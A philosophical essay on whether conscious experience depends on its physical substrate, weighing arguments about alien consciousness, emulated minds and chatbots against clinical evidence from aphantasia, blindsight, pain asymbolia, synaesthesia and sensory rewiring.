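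Defenders of IIT can say that the experience changes suddenly. In an example from *IIT 4.0*, six units form a single conscious system with a Φ of 6,747. After a slight change to the network, four of the units are slightly more integrated than all six together, so only those four form the main conscious system. Chalmers objected that a sudden loss would be an unexplained jump in the laws of nature, but IIT explains why the loss happens here. The patient could still be mistaken, because he might be left with a smaller experience and continue to describe the larger one. This may not trouble people who accept IIT, since they already think that behaviour need not match experience. The replacement argument is more persuasive to someone who is undecided about IIT but confident that a person could not be so wrong about their own experience.

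### Alien life

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that nothing but neurons may be able to do exactly what neurons do. They argue that consciousness can nevertheless occur in very different materials:

1. The universe contains, at some time or other, at least a thousand species with behaviour about as sophisticated as ours.
2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of those made of different materials are conscious.
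4. So consciousness can occur in substantially different materials.

They define sophisticated behaviour as complex cooperation, communication and pursuit of goals. For the first premise, they assume one technological civilisation per billion galaxies. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and the median scientific estimate in a survey was more than one civilisation per galaxy.

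Pober and Schwitzgebel draw on chemistry to support the second premise. Life on Earth builds its proteins from 20 amino acids, but the same chemical elements would allow about 10<sup>54</sup> alternative sets, and researchers have found thousands that would work about as well. Life in sulphuric acid instead of water might also use silicon widely, though probably not as the backbone of its molecules. They see no reason why only our chemistry could produce large bodies with fast, adaptable signalling.

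The third premise relies on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that the Earth is not in a special position in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel similarly assume that humans are not special among sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2% were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them, so they suppose that at least 20% are.

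The appeal to luck is open to question, because only conscious beings can wonder whether they were lucky to be conscious. Every one of them will find that it is conscious, even if 98% of sophisticated species feel nothing. Pober and Schwitzgebel's second argument avoids this problem. They argue that it would be simpler if any division between conscious and unconscious species matched some important difference in what they could do, and that there is no reason to expect every species with a different chemistry to lack an important ability.

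If the argument succeeds, it counts against the view that only our kind of living tissue can support experience, but it does not support organisational invariance. The aliens would differ from us in organisation as well as chemistry, as Pober and Schwitzgebel expect, so none of them would be our isomorphs. They could all be conscious and still have qualia quite unlike ours because of their materials. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still fear that an upload would be conscious but lose the redness of red or feel pain differently.

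The argument also does not settle whether computers can be conscious. Pober thinks we should assume that current computer chips cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we allow that other materials can support consciousness, we need a reason to exclude silicon. But both hold, in their paper *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, that the assumption in favour of aliens does not extend to machines designed to mimic superficial signs of consciousness. A chatbot that imitates human conversation may be such a machine. An emulation is a less clear case because its makers copy the internal causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour.

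### Whether consciousness would matter to psychology

Schwitzgebel thinks that people who hold that matching our abilities is not enough for consciousness face a further problem. Suppose two beings learn equally well, talk about themselves, cooperate with others and give up short-term gains for distant goals. If one could be conscious and the other not, none of these abilities would require consciousness. Yet we would expect consciousness to have some important function in the mind. He does not rule out such a pair, but he thinks that anyone who believes such a pair is possible needs to argue for it.

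This objection is weaker than it may seem. Consciousness could be as important in human psychology as nephrons are in kidneys, even if something else could perform the same function, and a psychologist who ignored consciousness could fail to explain how people learn or why they avoid pain. But a biological naturalist must give up the idea that consciousness is necessary for those abilities in every possible system.

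If a different mechanism could always perform the same function as the one that produces experience, it would be harder to know which animals and machines are conscious. Finding that an octopus learns to avoid an injury would be weaker evidence that the injury hurts. A biological naturalist would also want to know whether the octopus has the mechanism that makes injuries hurt in us, and nobody has yet identified that mechanism.

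## Human cases in which experience and ability come apart

Researchers can look for the mechanism behind an experience by studying people who lack it but keep abilities that usually go with it. None of these people can be a functional isomorph of someone who has the experience and says so. Suppose Ann says that she pictures her kitchen when she counts its windows, and Ben says that he counts his without picturing anything. Functional isomorphs in the same situation would give the same answer, so Ann's and Ben's brains must differ in functional organisation. Whenever we learn from people's reports that their experiences differ, a functionalist can say that the functional difference behind the reports also explains the difference in experience.

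Such cases therefore can't refute organisational invariance. But they can show whether an ability requires the experience that normally accompanies it, and support or undermine theories about which features of the brain matter for experience. A chemical, like a drug, could change people's reports only by changing their neurons' signals, so evidence that the chemical itself contributes to experience would be indirect.

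### Doing imagery tasks without images

People with aphantasia say that they cannot form mental images, usually visual ones. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, gives estimates of 1 to 4% of the population and says he is aphantasic himself, although he can easily imagine sounds. Researchers usually identify aphantasia with a questionnaire that asks people to imagine scenes such as a rising sun and rate 16 items from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision), so totals run from 16 to 80. Some researchers count only people who score 16 as aphantasic, while others accept scores of up to 32.

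Aphantasia is the closest natural example of a mind that lacks one feature of experience and otherwise works much as usual. Phillips describes a 2022 study in which Pounder and colleagues gave aphantasics and controls three tasks that most people say they do with mental images. Participants tapped boxes in the order in which they had changed colour, judged whether one shape was a rotated copy of another, and worked out how many moves it would take to rearrange coloured balls. The two groups were about equally accurate. Aphantasics were somewhat slower on the harder ball problems, and those with the lowest possible score on the imagery questionnaire were also slower on the rotation task.

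Some aphantasics may solve such problems with words. Most people remember horizontal and vertical stripes better than slanted ones, but in one memory experiment aphantasics showed no such difference, perhaps because they had memorised labels such as "two o'clock". Knight and colleagues designed a task in 2022 to prevent this labelling. They showed striped patches for a quarter of a second, covered them with another pattern and asked about the angle of the stripes nine seconds later. On half of the trials, participants also had to memorise a sequence of dots during the wait. Aphantasics still did as well as controls.

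Other measurements do separate the groups.

| What people do | People with typical imagery | People with aphantasia |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine something bright | Their pupils respond as if to light | No such response |
| Read a frightening story | They sweat more | Almost no change |
| Look at frightening pictures | They sweat more | They sweat more |
| Imagine a red or green pattern, then see one colour with each eye | They tend to see the imagined colour first | No such tendency |

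These results make it unlikely that aphantasics have ordinary images and just describe them differently. They also show that aphantasics differ from other people in more than what they say.

### Unconscious images or other abilities

Bence Nanay suggests in *Unconscious mental imagery* that some aphantasics have images they are not conscious of. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of imagery in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes (*Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*). They scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery (Matson 2025, *Mind blindness decoded*) while the participants looked at coloured stripes or tried to imagine them. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, and the researchers used a program to try to identify from the scans which pattern each person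 had in mind.

The program did this equally well for both groups. But when the researchers trained it on scans of people *seeing* the patterns, it could identify what people with typical imagery were imagining, but not what aphantasics were. The aphantasics' activity was also distributed differently between the two sides of the brain, and their visual cortex responded less when they saw the stripes. Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, thinks that aphantasics have images of a sort that are too weak or distorted to become conscious.

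Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, doubts that this activity is unconscious imagery. Unconscious images are supposed to explain how aphantasics remember what they have seen. The images could do this if they represented the same things as perception in the same format, but then a program trained on perception should have recognised them. If the content or the format is different, it is unclear why we should call the activity imagery. *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* makes the same criticism. For the question about isomorphs, the difference in activity matters more than whether we call it imagery, because functionalists can point to a difference in processing that could explain why one group has images and the other does not.

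A 2024 study, *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, found a closer match between strong and weak imagers. Participants held images they had just seen in memory, and the researchers could reconstruct these from brain activity equally well in both groups. The quality of the reconstruction also tracked how precisely people remembered. But equally good reconstructions show only that the researchers' program could extract the same information from both groups, and other parts of the brain might still use it differently.

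In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Block and three co-authors, including Michel and Morales, defend unconscious imagery. They think aphantasics can use the information in an image without experiencing it, which they call "blank access". They suggest that the pupil and sweat responses may have been missing because aphantasics didn't try to imagine anything, since the instruction would seem impossible to follow. Phillips answers that their pupils did widen when they had more items to imagine, so they were making an effort. The frightening stories also didn't depend on an instruction to imagine, and the experimenters checked that everyone had understood them.

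Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025), in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, avoided the problem of effort by never asking for an image in their main task. They tested 89 aphantasics and 62 controls online:

1. Participants saw red horizontal stripes and blue vertical stripes 50 times each and named the colour.
2. A red or blue circle then appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a striped patch, and they pressed a key to say which way the stripes ran.
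3. If the red circle revived an image of horizontal stripes, people should answer faster when the stripes were horizontal.

Controls answered faster when the colour and the direction matched, but aphantasics did not, even when Purkart and colleagues explicitly asked them to imagine the stripes. A learned connection between red and "horizontal", without an image, does not explain why only the controls benefited, because aphantasics could presumably learn that connection too.

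Phillips offers a different explanation of why aphantasics do so well. He distinguishes visual-object imagery, which represents how things look, including their colours, from spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. Brain damage can impair either one and spare the other. He thinks most aphantasics lack visual-object imagery but keep spatial imagery, which the questionnaire does not cover. They could then mentally rotate a shape without imagining its colour or texture. This would also explain why aphantasics who draw a scene from memory include fewer objects but put them in the right places.

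His account explains both the preserved abilities and the missing responses, which the other explanations struggle to do. If he is right, people with aphantasia lack both the experience of images of how things look and the functions those images serve. If Michel and colleagues are right, a representation can serve many of the functions of an image without any experience, which would make it easier to believe that an upload could do the same. But even they say that aphantasia differs from normal imagery in more than the absence of awareness.

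Purkart and colleagues note that many people with aphantasia may not know they have it. But when asked what they see when they picture a sunrise, they answer differently from other people, whereas an emulation of a person with vivid imagery would describe a vivid sunrise.

### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex can make a person blind in part of their visual field. Some people with this damage can still guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who could point to lights in his blind area and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. He thought he was guessing and was surprised to learn how well he had done. People with Anton syndrome, by contrast, are blind but insist that they can see.

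In a 2007 experiment, Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked another patient, G.Y., to guess whether a faint pattern was present in his blind area and then bet on his answer. G.Y. was right on about 70% of 200 trials but placed the larger bet on only about half of his correct guesses. He seems to have had information about the pattern without knowing when he could rely on it, although caution could also explain his small bets.

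Caution could explain the reports too. Phillips favours the view that people with blindsight have very poor conscious vision, which they are reluctant to call seeing. Signal detection theory, which separates how well people detect something from how willing they are to say so, shows how this might happen. Let *H* be the share of trials with a target on which someone says "yes", and *F* the share of trials without one on which they say "yes". Their sensitivity is

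*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If they instead have to choose which of two intervals contained the target, the simplest version of the theory predicts that they will be right with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ converts a distance back into a proportion. People with the same sensitivity can then give very different reports.

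| How cautious the person is | "Yes" with a target | "Yes" without a target | Correct when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cautious | 65% | 35% | About 70% |
| Cautious | 30% | 10% | About 70% |
| Very cautious | 5% | 0.8% | About 70% |

A person who is very cautious about reporting what they see would deny seeing nearly every target but choose correctly much more often than chance, even without unconscious vision. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested whether such caution could explain blindsight by measuring G.Y.'s sensitivity both when he answered yes or no and when he had to choose. His sensitivity was higher when he had to choose, whereas people with normal sight showed no such gap with faint targets. Constant caution would not produce the gap, but caution that varied from trial to trial might, because it would make his yes-or-no answers less consistent without affecting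 his choices much.

Whichever interpretation is correct, blindsight is far from normal vision. Patients usually need someone to tell them to guess, and they don't spontaneously reach for a glass of water in their blind area. Block has imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to guess without prompting, so that thoughts about what is in his blind area simply occur to him. No known patient can do this, and even a superblindsighter would say that he sees nothing there. Blindsight shows that some visual discrimination can occur without reported sight, but it gives no example of someone who does everything a sighted person does without seeing.

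### Pain that does not bother the patient

People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not seem to mind it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who developed the condition after damage to one side of the brain. The patients had no basic loss of sensation, but they did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on their bodies and showed little or no appropriate emotion. They also failed to react to threatening gestures and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

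Philosophers such as Nikola Grahek conclude that pain has at least two components, a sensation that lets us recognise it and an unpleasantness that makes us want it to stop. If so, a person can lose the unpleasantness and still recognise the sensation, which makes it easier to understand how an experience could lose one feature and keep others. But patients with asymbolia also lose the usual effects of the unpleasantness. A patient might say that a hot pan is painful and go on holding it, whereas an upload that had lost only the unpleasantness would still drop the pan.

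It is also uncertain whether the sensation itself has changed. Colin Klein argues that these patients have lost a more general concern for their bodies, which would explain why they ignore threats that cause no pain. On his view, the pain might feel much as it did before, but the patients can no longer care about what it signals. This is hard to distinguish from a loss of unpleasantness by observing withdrawal and emotion, as the doctors did, because we would expect the patient to stay still in either case.

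### Coloured hearing and functionalism

Some people with synaesthesia have coloured hearing, which means they see colours when they hear words. Science News' *When brains wring colors from words* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Gray and colleagues scanned 13 women with coloured hearing and 28 without it while they listened to spoken words. Only the women with coloured hearing showed pronounced activity in a part of the visual system that helps to identify colours.

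Some synaesthetes also have what Gray called the alien colour effect. The name of a colour makes them see a different colour, so that "red" might look green. Gray, Parslow and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence Against Functionalism from Neuroimaging of the Alien Colour Effect in Synaesthesia*, had previously found that this slowed people down when they had to name colours. In new scans, activity in the hippocampus, which may help to register conflicts between conscious experiences, distinguished synaesthetes with the effect from other synaesthetes and from controls. Gray and colleagues took this as evidence that the unwanted colours were real experiences and built an argument on them:

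1. A synaesthete can have the same colour quale when she hears a word as when she looks at a coloured surface.
2. Hearing a word and seeing a surface are different functions. In the alien colour effect they even interfere with each other.
3. If a quale were identical with its function, experiences with different functions would have different qualia.
4. So a quale is not identical with its function.

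Macpherson (2007), in *Synaesthesia, Functionalism and Phenomenology*, replies that Gray's argument targets only what she calls strong functionalism. Weak functionalists hold that experiences with different qualia must have different functions, but they allow one quale to have several. Organisational invariance is also only the principle that the same organisation produces the same experience. If red can come from sound in one person and light in another, their organisations differ, so the principle implies nothing about whether their qualia should match. Gray's argument therefore does not support the possibility of an upload with the same organisation as a person but different qualia.

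Strong functionalists have two replies. The first is to define an experience of red by a core role that every such experience plays, which they already need to do because nobody's experience of red has exactly the same causes and effects every time. Macpherson suggests, for example, that the experience is caused by activity in the colour area V4 and causes the belief that one is experiencing red. An experience of red could play this role whether it was triggered by sight or by sound. The suggestion is reasonable, but a role that mentions V4 would rule out red experiences in a brain without that area. A functionalist who wanted to include silicon brains would have to replace the mention of V4 with a description of what V4 does. The second reply is to define an experience by the role it plays when the system works normally and treat synaesthesia as a malfunction.

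Macpherson also questions whether synaesthetic and ordinary colour experiences are the same. The evidence that they are alike is strongest for people who see colours when they read letters or numbers. Some of them say that a black "5" looks black and red in the same place at the same time, which is unlike any ordinary experience of red. Coloured hearing might not have this feature, but there is less evidence that its colours resemble those we see.

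Synaesthetes' performance gives further reason for doubt. Gheri, Chopping and Morgan (2008), in *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search*, asked people who experience numbers as coloured to find the odd one out among black numerals. Their synaesthetic colours should have helped them in one condition and slowed them in another by acting as camouflage. Participants would find it hard to fake a result without knowing whether they should do better or worse than other people. Gheri and colleagues found no difference from controls in either condition and concluded that these colours arise too late in processing to affect the search. A scanning study, *Synaesthetic Colour in the Brain*, similarly found that synaesthetic colours did not affect activity in V4 as real colours did.

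These results weaken Gray's first premise, because two experiences that affect the brain so differently may also differ in quality. They don't prove that synaesthetes are only remembering colours, since a vivid experience might occur too late to guide a search.

### When cortex receives a new kind of input

Synaesthesia may involve a pathway from areas that process words to an area that normally processes colours. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë ask what happens in general when part of the cortex starts to receive signals from an unusual source. They call it cortical dominance if activity there keeps its normal quality, and cortical deference if it takes on a quality that suits the new source.

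| Case | New source of signals | Where the signals arrive | Apparent experience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an arm | Touch on the face | Area for touch on the arm | Touch on the missing arm as well as the face | Dominance |
| Coloured hearing | Spoken words | Colour area | Colour as well as sound | Dominance |
| Blindness from an early age | Fingertips reading Braille | Visual cortex | Touch | Deference |

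The Braille case is the best evidence for deference, because the subjects could describe what they felt. Experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of Braille readers who had been blind since birth or early childhood. The readers made mistakes and felt that dots were missing or added. In sighted people, the same pulses disrupt vision, but they did not affect touch.

The age at which people lose their sight may affect whether their visual cortex takes on a new use, although the findings conflict. One group found activity in the visual cortex during Braille reading in four people blind from birth and in four who had lost their sight later, at an average age of about eight and a half. Another group found none in people who had become blind at 14 or 15. Because the visual cortex had not taken on a new use in those people, the question of what that use would feel like did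 not arise.

Experiments on ferrets show why verbal reports matter. Surgeons rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex on one side of the brain. Researchers then used the normal side to train the animals to respond differently to light and sound. When they presented light to the rewired side, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. Hurley and Noë mention that Block doubted that the experience had changed along with the function. His doubt is reasonable, because the ferrets could not say whether they saw the light or heard it as a noise.

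Deference can occur without any change in the nerves. In Paul Bach-y-Rita's experiments, blind people wore a camera that controlled a set of vibrators on their back or thigh. At first they felt only the vibrations. After practice, sometimes for only a few minutes, they began to perceive objects at a distance in front of them, some partly hidden behind others. This happened only if they moved the camera themselves. Hurley and Noë infer that the quality of an experience depends on a person's practical grasp of how movement changes what they sense. For example, an object takes up more of the view as someone approaches it, whether the view comes through their eyes or the skin on their back.

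On this account, the arm area keeps its old quality after an amputation because signals from the face have no systematic connection with the person's movements. Hurley and Noë predict that if patients stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror, they would stop feeling touch on the missing arm and feel it only on the face. They admit that they have not worked out an explanation of synaesthesia. Their account also explains the difference between seeing and touching better than the difference between red and green, since it is much less obvious how looking at a tomato and looking at a lime involve different patterns of movement.

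Experiments with goggles that swap left and right produced a disagreement much like the one about inverted colours. James Taylor reported in 1962 that after long practice a wearer's vision returned to normal. Charles Harris thought that vision stayed reversed but came to seem normal because people's sense of where their limbs were had reversed to match it. The wearer would say the same things in either case. Hurley and Noë predict that two wearers with exactly the same practical abilities would have the same experience, but anyone who thinks qualities can vary while abilities stay the same will reject that prediction. Brain scans might show which processes had adapted, but a difference in those processes would be a functional difference, so the wearers being compared would not be isomorphs.

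In cases of deference, visual cortex can apparently support an experience of touch. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the region contributes a visual quality just because of what its tissue is like. A functionalist would expect the result, because the region now does a different job. But the rewiring also changes the neurons' connections and patterns of activity, and perhaps their chemistry, so someone who ties experience to physical details can accept the result as well.

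Dominance seems to favour the view that tissue determines the quality of an experience, since the arm area still produces a feeling in the arm after its signals start coming from elsewhere. A functionalist can answer that the area still affects the rest of the brain as it did before, and that this part of its role determines the feeling. To separate the two explanations, we would need a region whose inputs and outputs had both changed while the feeling it produced stayed the same. Even that would only compare living neurons in different roles. If every rewired region produced the feeling associated with its new role, a chip in the same role still might not produce it.
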